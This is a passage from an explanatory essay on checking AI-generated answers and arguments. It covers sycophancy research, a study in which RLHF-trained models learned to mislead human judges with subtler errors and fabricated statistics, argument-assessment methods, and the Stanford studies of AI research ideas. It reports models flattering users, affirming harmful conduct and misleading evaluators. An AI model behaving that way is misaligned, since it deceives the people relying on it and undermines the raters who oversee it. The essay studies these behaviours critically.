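OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times, and newer models may respond to challenges differently. Later research suggests that one of the tactics works on people. The abstract of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Rand, 2025) reports that training and prompting methods made models up to 51% and 27% more persuasive, respectively, on political issues. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also reduced factual accuracy. According to The Decoder, the researchers compared eight strategies and found that flooding people with facts and evidence was the most persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective. However, the research tested attempts to change people's political opinions, and no participants were checking an answer to a business problem.

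Many users of recent chatbots complain of the reverse problem, in which the model apologises and changes a correct answer when they object to it. This is one form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than the facts warrant. A consultant who wrongly preferred another brand could get a sycophantic model to recommend it.

The largest recent test, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), covered a broader form of sycophancy. It measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek, affirmed something the user had done or was planning to do. Overall, the models did so 49% more often than people did.

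In one part of the test, the researchers used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong, and used that vote in place of a correct answer. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in a separate set of statements about deceptive, illegal or otherwise harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

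A model can flatter a user while disagreeing with them. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they think they did something wrong and gets the reply "You did what's right for you", which contradicts the user's statement but affirms the user. GPT-4 did something similar with the consultants, praising their assessments while sticking to its recommendation. A reader who watches only for agreement would miss the flattery in both cases.

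Flattery of this kind affects people's judgment. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were about 25% more convinced that they were right, and about 10% less willing to make amends, than those who talked to a non-sycophantic one. Across all three experiments, the 2,405 participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better and trusted the sycophantic models more.

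### What a defence or a concession is worth

A model's reaction to a challenge is evidence about its answer only if the reaction differs between good answers and bad ones. Goldman's formula for agreement between experts works here too. Let F mean that the answer is flawed and C that the model concedes when challenged. After a concession, the reader should multiply the odds that the answer is flawed by

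P(C | F) / P(C | not F)

Suppose a sycophantic model concedes in 90% of cases when its answer is flawed and 80% when it is sound, so that a concession is 1.125 times as likely when the answer is flawed. A reader who initially put the probability of a flaw at 50% should raise it to 53% after a concession, which hardly justifies asking. Suppose instead that a stubborn model defends 90% of its flawed answers and 95% of its sound ones. After a firm defence, the probability of a flaw falls from 50% to 49%.

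The less usual reaction would be more informative. The stubborn model concedes twice as often when it is wrong (10%) as when it is right (5%), so a concession would raise the probability of a flaw to 67%. To use this, the reader would have to know both rates, which could well change with the topic or the wording of the challenge.

Each study covered only one kind of case. The consultants worked on a task that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong, so readers can't tell from the logs whether it would have defended a correct recommendation differently. The Reddit posts all came from writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, so the 51% alone isn't enough to work out how much a model's approval should reassure someone who doesn't know whether they behaved badly.

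Asking for criticism has the same problem. A user who asks a chatbot for three weaknesses in the printing-press outline will almost certainly get three, and would get three for a much better outline, so the list is very weak evidence about the outline's quality. Asking "is there anything wrong with this?" makes it easier for the model to answer no, but a model that tends to please users may still find fault because the question implies doubt.

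The individual criticisms can still be useful when they are specific enough to check. A reader can look up the objection about trading towns and judge it by what they find, regardless of who or what raised it. But "This oversimplifies a complex event" applies to nearly any short account of the Reformation, and the reader can do nothing with it. Even when the objections are specific, a complete non-expert may still not know which of three plausible ones matters most.

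Researchers have built models that write critiques to help human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues observed that most studies of these models hadn't tested them on the kind of subtle errors that mislead people. Non-experts most need critiques for errors of this kind.

### Training on approval

Wen and colleagues investigated a possible reason why wrong answers can be so convincing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a chatbot on people's ratings, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the chatbot towards outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve of a wrong answer because it is well argued, the training may reward good arguments for wrong answers.

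To test this, the researchers trained small models on two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. In the second, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Each group judged outputs from before and after the training for 250 questions.

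| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, general chatbot ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passage questions, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. In the second row, the judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing.

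Before training, the passage model's arguments often revealed that its answer was wrong. It might start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, their logical errors were subtler, and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with fabricated statistics, and a judge wrote that they showed the answer was correct. Programs also became harder to read after training, so judges relied more on their own test cases, and some incorrect programs passed all of them.

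These figures come from models that were tiny by current standards, and a later re-analysis found serious faults in how the researchers had trained them. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published by ICLR Blogposts, explains that the training code cut the passages so short that roughly 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted the ratings saw no passage at all. As a result, the model being trained had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could mainly learn to sound correct.

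When the re-analysts restored the full passages and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the misleading pattern disappeared. The pattern also disappeared when they used the newer model with the shortened passages, but accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human judges. They still think that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they expect that the original figures overstate its effect.

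The re-analysis weakens the claim about ordinary training more than the claim about readers. Readers with the passage on the screen still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to argue without having the facts. A chatbot user asking about an unfamiliar subject may be worse off because they have no passage to consult, though they also have no three-minute limit.

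Training on approval might also help explain sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred replies that took their side, so a developer who trained on such preferences would be rewarding agreement. In other conversations, defending an answer confidently may win more approval than admitting an error. The same kind of training could therefore produce both the defences the consultants got and the agreement Reddit users would get. Randazzo and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's design favoured keeping users engaged, but their logs of its replies aren't enough to determine what in its training produced them.

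### Whether people question finished work

All this assumes that users challenge the model. *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined how often they do. Anthropic used its own models to check 9,830 back-and-forth conversations from one week in January for 11 user behaviours that it associates with skilled use.

In about 12% of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. Users in these conversations were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal, but they were less likely to examine the result. They were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts, and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude to explain its reasoning.

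Anthropic suggests that people may see no need to question work that looks finished. It also gives less worrying explanations: people may care less about facts when designing a web page than when writing a legal analysis, or they may have run the code or shown the document to a colleague outside the chat. The differences are only a few points, and the study can't show that polish caused them because nobody assigned users to make artifacts.

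In the same data, users who built on earlier exchanges instead of accepting the first response were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning. Anthropic didn't measure whether these users ended up with better answers, but it advises people to stay in the conversation and push back. The consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers did much the same thing.

### Leaving the conversation to check

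According to Walsh's article, the researchers who studied the consultants suggest verifying facts outside the chat, asking the model for neutral, academic replies, and having separate judge models criticise the output.

Asking for neutral replies might remove some of the compliments, but evidence suggests that tone matters less than content. In one experiment with 804 people, Cheng and colleagues varied both whether a reply was warm or machine-like and whether it took the person's side. Warmth made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People who saw the adviser as more objective were swayed more by sycophantic replies, so a dry academic style could make such replies more persuasive if readers took it as a sign of impartiality.

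Checking outside the chat has a clearer advantage, since the consultant no longer has to weigh a new argument after every question. Randazzo and colleagues didn't assign some consultants to check outside the chat and others to check inside it, so the study doesn't show how much this helps. The closest evidence is the 84% success rate of consultants without AI, who worked from the notes and data and never saw GPT-4's case for the wrong brand. But reading a persuasive answer and then trying to assess it fairly is a different task. These consultants were also trained for this sort of problem, and someone who can't read a balance sheet would gain much less from working through one alone.

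An outside check can fail. The judges in Wen and colleagues' study couldn't question the model, but they had the original passage or could run the program themselves. Many still approved wrong outputs. They had little time, and the programmers' tests were too simple to expose the faults. In one example, a program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set.

A consultant could strengthen an outside check by working out a provisional answer from the company's data before opening the chat. If GPT-4 then recommended a different brand, the consultant could ask which figures its choice depended on, close the chat and recalculate them from the original spreadsheet. The consultant could treat the reply as a list of things to check and ignore its apologies and compliments.

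This works because a reader can recalculate the results from the data. The printing-press outline is harder to check because the step from its facts to a cause isn't in any spreadsheet. To test that step, a reader needs a way to examine the argument that doesn't depend on the chatbot's own account of why it is sound.

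## Checking structure with a general procedure for arguments

A reader can examine an argument without consulting its author, by taking it apart and testing each piece with the same questions. In *How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?*, the argumentation theorists Hinton and Wagemans did this with a column that GPT-3 wrote for the British newspaper the Guardian in September 2020.

The newspaper had asked GPT-3 for about 500 words on why people have nothing to fear from AI. GPT-3 produced eight drafts, and editors assembled the published piece from parts of each, so the order of the paragraphs was partly their work. Hinton and Wagemans assessed the individual arguments, not the cohesion of the whole. GPT-3 is long obsolete, so their verdict on it is now of historical interest, but anyone can still apply the procedure to a new text.

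### From a paragraph to a premise and a conclusion

They used the Comprehensive Assessment Procedure for Natural Argumentation (CAPNA), which Hinton had developed for arguments written by people. The analyst first decides whether a passage contains an argument, since a string of assertions can sound like reasoning even when none supports another. If there is an argument, the analyst rewrites it in the form "conclusion, because premise". This is a simple kind of argument reconstruction, which means writing out a text's premises and conclusion to show which claims are meant to support which.

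The analyst then names the lever, Hinton and Wagemans' word for the assumption that connects the premise to the conclusion. In "the bridge is safe because the engineer says so", the lever is that the engineer is an authority on whether the bridge is safe. In an argument from similarity, the lever is that two things are alike in the way that matters. Because the lever depends on the type of argument, the analyst has to identify the type before testing the argument.

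The assessment covers process, reasoning and expression. For process, the analyst asks whether the argument bears on the question under discussion, whether the writer has accepted the burden of proof, and whether the conclusion adds anything to the premise. The argument should also be permissible and polite in its setting. For reasoning, the analyst asks whether the premise is acceptable and whether the lever is solid.

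To check how the argument is expressed, the analyst makes sure that the language is clear, that words keep the same meaning throughout, and that they make sense together. The argument should state all its important premises and shouldn't depend on a confusion about how words relate to the world. If it fails any of these tests, the analyst rejects it or rewords it and checks it again.

### One acceptable argument out of five

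Nine of the column's seventeen paragraphs seemed to contain an argument. Hinton and Wagemans left out two that repeated others and two that argued against the assigned position, and published full assessments of the remaining five.

| Argument after reconstruction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| People need not worry about AI, because they have nothing to fear from it | Rejected: the conclusion repeats the premise |
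| AI needs attention, because every other living thing does | Rejected: AI isn't similar to living things in the relevant way |
| GPT-3 is a servant of humans, because it only does what they program it to do | Accepted |
| The column contributes to the debate about AI, because an American reader said so | Rejected: an unnamed reader is not an authority |
| Robots need rights, because we have rights | Rejected as worded: it is off the topic, and "we" is unclear when a machine is writing |

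An argument can pass every test and still add almost nothing to its author's case, as the accepted argument does in this column. To reassure anyone, GPT-3 would also have had to argue that a servant of humans is no danger to them. Hinton and Wagemans point out that this further step would fail because "humans" would change its meaning. The people who control a machine are only some humans, and they could use it to harm others.

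### Where the analysts had to decide for themselves

The written questions left a lot to judgment. The premise that every living thing needs attention is false if taken literally, because most organisms don't need it. Hinton and Wagemans made it acceptable by taking "living thing" to mean a complex emotional being. They then rejected the lever, arguing that an AI cannot have emotions, which is a claim about machines that no procedure for arguments can establish.

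They were more lenient about the argument on robots' rights. They noted that people have extended rights to animals and possibly to plants, and tentatively accepted that robots might be similar enough. They also offered a version of the argument without the confusing "we", which they called respectable but still off topic. An analyst who knew less about the debate over robot rights, or had firmer views on it, could easily have judged the argument differently.

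Reconstructing an argument can also change it. In the column, the American reader says only that GPT-3's writing is entertaining, not that it contributes to any debate. Hinton and Wagemans connected the two themselves, then rejected the argument because the reader was not an authority. Another analyst might have found no argument there, or objected that the quotation doesn't support the writer's point.

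Hinton and Wagemans describe their evaluations as robust and largely in line with their intuitive judgments. This is a weak test because the intuitions were their own, and they didn't report how often a second team would have agreed. The procedure does make disagreements easier to locate. Someone who thinks Hinton and Wagemans were too generous about robots can point to the question they answered wrongly, which is hard to do when a reader says only that an argument felt strong.

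### Critical questions, and how current models answer them

The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton catalogued common patterns of argument, known as argumentation schemes, and gave each one a set of critical questions. An argument that fits a scheme provides some reason to accept its conclusion until one of the questions exposes a weakness. For an appeal to expert opinion, the questions include whether the person is an expert in the right field and whether other experts agree. With these questions, the reader doesn't have to work out the possible weaknesses from scratch.

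Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, used these questions to test nine recent models on 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferable answer. Each model gave a verdict and a justification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then identified the justification's scheme and adapted the scheme's questions to the dilemma, and the model under test answered them. Two language models acting as judges rated each answer on acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, the three parts of cogency.

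Every model's answers failed on relevance less than 0.5% of the time, whereas GPT-3 had strayed from the topic in several of its arguments. Most failures were due to insufficient reasons, and two models accounted for about two-thirds of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell short on overall sufficiency in 51.1% of its scored defences, and Llama 3.3 gave inadequate grounds for at least one answer in 46.9%. If outlines are similar, readers of recent AI output should spend less time checking that each point is on topic and more time checking whether the points are sufficient.

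A low score in this test isn't always a sign of bad reasoning. Low-scoring defences contained more words such as "may" and "might", and Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring doesn't show whether a model was right to qualify its claims. A model that conceded a point in response to a good objection could lose marks for it. The judges were also models, but in 89.6% of cases they agreed on whether a defence had failed, and people settled the rest. If each judge failed about 18% of defences, which was the overall failure rate, they would agree 70% of the time by chance, so kappa would be roughly 0.65.

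Henselmans and colleagues also compared each justification with the reasoning the model produced before giving its verdict. In at least a fifth of the dilemmas, the two followed different schemes. Critical questions therefore test the argument as written, which may not be the one that led the model to its conclusion. This matters less for an outline, because the reader wants to know whether the outline's reasoning holds up.

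Readers should still answer the questions themselves, because a chatbot given the questions will probably produce a fluent defence, as GPT-4 did for the consultants. They also can't safely leave the whole analysis to a model, because Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) found in *ArgGYM* that models often recovered parts of a formal argument's structure without completing the task.

### The printing-press outline taken apart

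Once reconstructed, the outline's main step is that the printing press caused the Reformation because towns with presses turned Protestant more often than towns without them. The lever, the assumption that links the reason to the conclusion, is that one thing causes another if the two tend to occur together. Few people would accept this once they saw it written out. If towns with goldsmiths had also turned Protestant more often, nobody would conclude that goldsmiths caused the Reformation.

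Walton calls this pattern an argument from correlation to cause. His critical questions are whether there really is a correlation, whether it could be a coincidence, and whether some third factor could have produced both things. A checker can also ask whether the causation could run the other way. The outline gives no dates for the presses in its third point, so some towns might have turned Protestant before printers moved there.

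The outline also includes no rival explanation. It leaves out the trading towns, and even a reader who knows no history can think of other possibilities. For example, rich or well-educated towns might have been quicker to adopt both a new machine and a new religion.

The outline's other facts do help. The press came into use before Luther's protest, and the mass printing of his pamphlets suggests how the press could have spread his ideas. CAPNA applies only to single pairs of premise and conclusion, so a reader who followed it mechanically would reject each fact as insufficient and miss that the three are stronger together. Even together, they don't rule out a third factor.

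The conclusion also has a problem of expression, because "caused" could mean that there would have been no Reformation without the press, or only that the press helped it along. The third point is about towns changing their religion, but the conclusion covers the whole Reformation, including Luther's original break with Rome. The conclusion would therefore go beyond the evidence even if every rival explanation failed. "Printing helped Protestantism spread among towns" would be closer to what the outline's facts could support.

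### Whether someone has already filled the gap

The procedure shows that something is missing from the outline, but not whether researchers have since supplied it. In this case, the economist Rubin tried to supply it in *Printing and Protestants* (2014), estimating that having a press by 1500 raised a city's chance of being Protestant in 1600 by at least 29 percentage points. To separate the effect of printing from other differences between cities, he used their distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg had built his press.

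The first printers were Gutenberg's apprentices or business partners, and they kept the alloys for casting metal type secret, so printing spread outwards from Mainz. Cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press simply because of where they were. If those cities were also more likely to turn Protestant, and distance from Mainz affected religion in no other way, printing must account for the difference.

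Suppose that 40% of cities near Mainz had presses and 35% turned Protestant, compared with 20% and 25% of cities further away. The estimated effect of having a press, using these invented figures, is

(0.35 − 0.25) / (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.5

or 50 percentage points. Rubin's actual calculation was more elaborate and allowed for a city's size, whether it had a bishop or a university, and its distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where Luther and Huldrych Zwingli led their movements.

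The working-paper version, *Printing and Protestants* (2011), gives estimates of 52.1 percentage points for 1530, 43.6 for 1560 and 28.7 for 1600. Without using distance from Mainz, Rubin found differences of only 9.4 points for 1560 and 11.0 for 1600, and no significant difference for 1530. He thinks the most likely reason is that the Church was one of the printers' largest early customers. Presses often went to cities where the Church was strong, and those cities were slower to become Protestant.

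A non-expert who suspected that rich towns attracted both printers and Protestants would have expected the effect to shrink after this correction. According to Rubin, it grew, because the hidden factor had made the effect look smaller. By asking critical questions, a reader can discover that a third factor might matter, but not whether it has inflated or reduced the apparent effect.

Rubin's data also complicate the outline's third point, the seemingly simple claim that "towns that had printing presses turned Protestant more often". Across all the European cities he studied, those with presses were somewhat less likely to turn Protestant than those without, although the difference could be due to chance. But of the top German-speaking printing centres in the 1470s, 70% had adopted the Reformation by 1530, compared with 32.6% of German-speaking cities overall. Whether the claim is true therefore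 depends on which towns the writer means and which other factors the comparison accounts for.

Judging how much of the gap Rubin has filled takes further knowledge. His estimate fails if being near Mainz influenced religion in some other way. He found that distance from Mainz didn't predict whether a city had a bishop or was self-governing, which is reassuring. But when he tried a different statistical model for the working paper, the results were weaker, and the estimate for 1600 became negative, though not significantly so. *Rethinking “Distance From”* has since re-examined the method itself, using Wittenberg and Mainz as its cases.

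Specialists also know of rival explanations that a layperson probably wouldn't think of. *Adopting a new religion* (2011) proposes that local lords watched their neighbours when deciding whether to convert. They couldn't be sure the Holy Roman Emperor would tolerate Protestantism, so converting was safer if a strong territory nearby had already done so. On this view, lords' calculations mattered more than how easily people could learn about the new faith, which is what printing would have helped most.

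Technical skill may also have been a common cause of early printing and the Reformation. Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini (2019), in *A Time to Print, a Time to Reform*, found that towns with early public mechanical clocks were also more likely to get presses early, perhaps because both machines needed people with advanced technical skills. Such people might have been open to new religious ideas too. In the published version (2021), the clock's effect on the Reformation was mostly indirect, and the press still influenced the adoption of Protestantism.

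None of this supports the outline's conclusion as it stands. Rubin measured whether presses made cities more likely to adopt Protestantism, and he says the Reformation had more than one cause. His work would support the narrower conclusion that printing helped Protestantism spread, provided the revised outline also explained how he dealt with the differences between cities.

### Giving every part a job

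Structural coherence, or how well a text's parts are ordered and related, requires a separate check. The reader writes one line on what each part does for the conclusion, then tries removing the part and moving it. For the printing-press outline, the result might look like this:

| Point | Its job | What its removal changes |
|---|---|---|
| The press came into use around 1450 | Puts the supposed cause before the effect | The reader can no longer see which came first |
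| Printers turned out Luther's pamphlets in large numbers | Shows how printing could have spread his ideas | The link between presses and Protestants has no explanation |
| Towns with presses turned Protestant more often | Compares places with and without printing | No evidence is left that printing made a difference |

Every point serves a different purpose, so the outline has no padding. If the chatbot had added that printing made Luther's writings widely available, that point would have served the same purpose as the one about pamphlets, and the reader could have cut either.

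Reordering the points is less revealing here. Swapping the points about the pamphlets and the towns hardly affects the argument, because each supports the conclusion separately. Order would matter more in a revised outline, where a section on rival explanations would have to come after the pattern they are meant to explain and before the conclusion that depends on ruling them out. If a reader can shuffle all the points without any effect, the outline is a list, which may suit a survey of causes but not an argument whose points are supposed to build on each other.

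The table has no row for ruling out rivals. A reader could easily overlook this, because a missing part is harder to notice than a useless one. Walton's questions help by listing what an argument of this type needs to include.

The removal test can mislead when a part contains an objection. Deleting a paragraph on rival explanations might make the conclusion look stronger, so a reader who checks only whether the case got weaker would cut it. That would be a mistake, because the paragraph lets the audience see how well the conclusion withstands criticism.

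The closest experimental evidence on such checks is discouraging. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-generated plans for five writing tasks and drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained a deliberate fault: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps. One group had to say what a step in the plan assumed. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

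People who had considered assumptions accepted faulty plans less often than those who had imagined changes, but neither group did clearly better than the control group. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, they got a conflicting result, with the assumptions group's odds of a correct judgment only 0.45 times the control group's. They still recommend asking about assumptions, which seems too confident on this evidence.

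A plan for a writing task isn't an argument, and the participants only imagined changing a step. Rewriting an outline without one of its points takes more work and may reveal more. Still, the experiment gives no reason to expect that quickly asking "what if this were missing?" will catch many faults.

### Learning to find the lever

Longer training might work better than a single prompt. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot tutor called LFTutor. It uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's division of an argument into a claim (the conclusion), grounds (the evidence) and a warrant (the assumption that links them, much like the lever in CAPNA). If someone says that a candidate is unfit for office because a friend was involved in scandals, the warrant is that the friend's behaviour reflects on the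 candidate, and LFTutor asks the learner to defend it.

Twenty people debated with both LFTutor and an ordinary chatbot. They rated LFTutor's helpfulness at 4.15 on a five-point scale and the chatbot's at 3.35. The ratings show that people liked the lessons, but not that anyone got better at finding fallacies in new texts. The tutoring was also built around texts that contained fallacies, and Shi and colleagues counted it as a fault if a tutor gave up its position. Learners might therefore start finding fault with sound arguments too, and only a test that included both sound and fallacious arguments could reveal this.

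### Faults that are not on the page

A patient reader can find some faults without knowing the subject because they lie in how the sentences relate to each other. These include a gap between the evidence and the conclusion, a point repeated in different words, a term that changes meaning, and a conclusion that claims more than its premises support. Finding them still takes judgment, as Hinton and Wagemans' disputable readings of GPT-3's text show.

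Missing literature leaves no such trace. A chatbot could write an outline arguing that printing had little to do with the Reformation and cite the book historians Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, who in 1958 dismissed the opposite view as a "ridiculous thesis". The reasoning could be tidy and the quotation genuine, but a reader who didn't know Rubin's work wouldn't realize that the outline had left out the main statistical evidence against its argument.

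A general procedure can also miss an outdated framing. An outline might attribute the prosperity of Protestant regions to the Protestant work ethic, as the sociologist Max Weber did in 1905. It could define its terms, answer a few objections and give every part a purpose. But an economic historian would ask why it leaves out later work by Sascha Becker and Ludger Wößmann, who credit the reformers' emphasis on literacy instead.

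Wrong emphasis is harder still to see from structure alone. Suppose an outline on the spread of Protestantism gives three paragraphs to pamphlets and one sentence to the decisions of local lords. Removing any part would weaken the argument. But whether the lords deserve more space than the pamphlets depends on how much they mattered in the sixteenth century, which the reader can't work out from the outline.

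## Research ideas scored before and after they were carried out

A reader who can't judge a plan by reading it can sometimes test it by carrying it out. In two linked studies, a team at Stanford University had experts score research proposals written by people and by an AI system, then paid other experts to carry some of them out. The scores from the first study show how much a skilled reader can learn from a detailed plan alone, and the scores from the second show how far the results supported those judgments.

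### The proposals on paper

The work was in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers to propose a new way of prompting language models on one of seven topics, such as factual accuracy or social bias. They had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Most thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

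For each human proposal, an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one on the same topic. It retrieved related papers and generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. It then ranked the distinct ideas by comparing them in pairs.

All the proposals followed one template, from the problem statement to a step-by-step experiment plan, and a language model rewrote them in the same style. In a small test, experts who tried to pick out the AI ideas were right only half the time. The uniform format and style addressed a problem in the literary experiment, where judges may have recognised AI prose and voted against it.

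Seventy-nine experts then scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The AI ideas averaged 5.62 for novelty, compared with 4.86 for the human ideas, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas also scored slightly higher for expected effectiveness (5.48 against 5.10) and overall (4.83 against 4.69), but neither difference was statistically significant.

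Even experts found the proposals hard to judge. The researchers split the reviewers into two halves and checked whether the halves agreed on which ideas belonged in the top quarter and which in the bottom. They agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at two major conferences agreed 66.0% and 71.9% of the time. Overall scores for the proposals barely correlated with how feasible reviewers thought an idea was (0.10), but correlated strongly with how exciting they found it (0.85).

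### A hundred hours on each idea

For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited researchers to carry out proposals. The recruits named their preferred topics, and the team randomly assigned each a human or an AI idea from those topics. Forty-three people finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a four-page paper. Fifty-eight expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, then scored the papers and code.

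| Score (1–10) | Human ideas, before → after | AI ideas, before → after | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 | 1.35 |

Before the experiments, the "effectiveness" score measured how well reviewers expected a method to work, and afterwards it measured how well the method had worked. On the second scale, a 3 meant the method was mostly on par with existing ones, and a 5 meant the results were mixed. The AI ideas scored about midway between the two, and the human ideas scored close to 5. Neither group did well overall, since even a 4 meant rejection from a major conference.

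Overall scores fell by 1.98 points for the AI ideas and by 0.63 for the human ones. The difference between the two falls is statistically significant overall and for novelty, excitement and effectiveness. But the final scores don't differ significantly on any of the four measures when each idea counts once. For effectiveness, the p-value is 0.27, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 27% of the time if the two kinds of idea were equally good.

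The human ideas rate significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness and overall score if each of the 181 reviews counts separately. However, it is safer to count each idea once, because the four or five reviews of a project are all affected by how that project happened to turn out, so they aren't independent evidence about whether human or AI ideas are better. Si and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that the final scores would differ, and they accept that the mixed results don't confirm it. The study therefore supports the claim that experts had overrated the AI ideas more than the human ones, but not the claim that the human ideas turned out better.

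Another 23 recruits started but didn't finish. One had an idea too vague to carry out, and the others gave personal reasons. If people are more likely to quit for such reasons when a project is going badly, the finished projects may make the ideas look somewhat better than they are.

### What reviewers noticed only in the results

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' comments into ten categories and compared the two rounds. In the first round, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. In the second round, almost all reviewers considered how the method had performed. A reviewer of an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" gave it a low overall score because it did little better than simply prompting a model to be empathetic.

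When reviewers read the finished experiments, they also noticed problems unrelated to the main result. They objected that one project measured success differently from earlier work, that another compared its method with only the simplest alternatives, and that a third needed too much computing power. They had almost entirely overlooked missing comparisons and heavy computing needs when reading the proposals, although each proposal included a detailed experiment plan.

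Some of these faults may come from how the researcher carried out the idea, since running too few comparisons can make a good idea look weak. Poor execution would explain the gap between human and AI ideas only if the AI ideas were carried out less well. Reviewers rated the code 3.58 out of 5 for both groups, but researchers spent an average of 94 hours on each AI idea and 113 on each human idea. When each review is counted separately, the AI projects also scored significantly lower for technical soundness, which could reflect poorer plans or less careful work.

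Carrying out a plan also exposes errors that someone could have found by looking things up. One AI proposal relied on ethical dilemmas from a dataset that didn't exist, according to the researcher assigned to the proposal. Another named two real collections of text, but neither contained the information about speakers' social backgrounds that the experiment needed. A quick search would have shown that both collections exist, but not that they lacked this information.

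### Whether the researchers had changed the ideas

A proposal could also score worse because someone changed it while carrying it out. The team allowed changes to experimental details, such as which dataset to use, but not to the proposed method. Participants had to report every change they wanted to make, and the team checked each one. The human ideas had 2.9 changes on average and the AI ideas 3.1. Reviewers compared each paper with its original outline and rated the two groups almost equally faithful (6.48 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas).

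The researchers replaced the planned human evaluators with automatic scoring in six ideas, all of them AI-generated, to save time and money. A reviewer of one original proposal had praised its plan to recruit native speakers as a possible major contribution. After a language model replaced the native speakers, another reviewer complained that nobody could tell whether the outputs had really improved.

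Si and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without these six ideas. The overall score of the remaining AI ideas fell by 2.01 points, slightly more than for the full group, and all four differences remained significant. This rules out the lost human evaluations as the main cause. Other changes could still have contributed a little, since researchers changed the measure of success 13 times in the 24 AI projects and 5 times in the 19 human ones.

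The ban on changing the method made the comparison fair but the research less realistic. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, point out that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one its authors started with. They describe a project that used only a few hundred training examples to teach a model to generate text from tables. The first results suggested that a model could learn to copy words from a table with so few examples, but not to write fluent sentences. The researchers kept the copying mechanism and added a model that could already write. Because the Stanford study banned such changes, it tested the proposals as written rather than what a good researcher could have made of them.

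### How well the first scores predicted the last

Within each group, the ideas that the first reviewers rated highly did hardly any better than the others, which suggests that the reviewers were not good at spotting promising ideas. The correlation between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the human ideas. For overall score, the correlations were −0.09 and 0.16. The AI ideas that had most excited the first reviewers tended to be rated less exciting than the others afterwards (−0.32), though this could be chance.

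The groups are too small to show that the first scores were useless. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.25 to 0.54. The first reviewers also barely agreed with each other, so an average of two to four of their scores couldn't have predicted much even if each reviewer had some insight.

With scores this noisy, the AI ideas may also have fallen further because of regression to the mean. Unusually high or low scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, because they were partly due to luck. An idea that happened to get three generous reviewers will probably score lower with three new ones, even if nobody carries it out. The AI ideas started higher, so luck may have inflated their first scores more.

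The difference between the falls in effectiveness, 1.83 points, is the sum of the AI ideas' lead at the start and their deficit at the end:

(6.00 − 4.83) + (4.78 − 4.13) = 1.17 + 0.65

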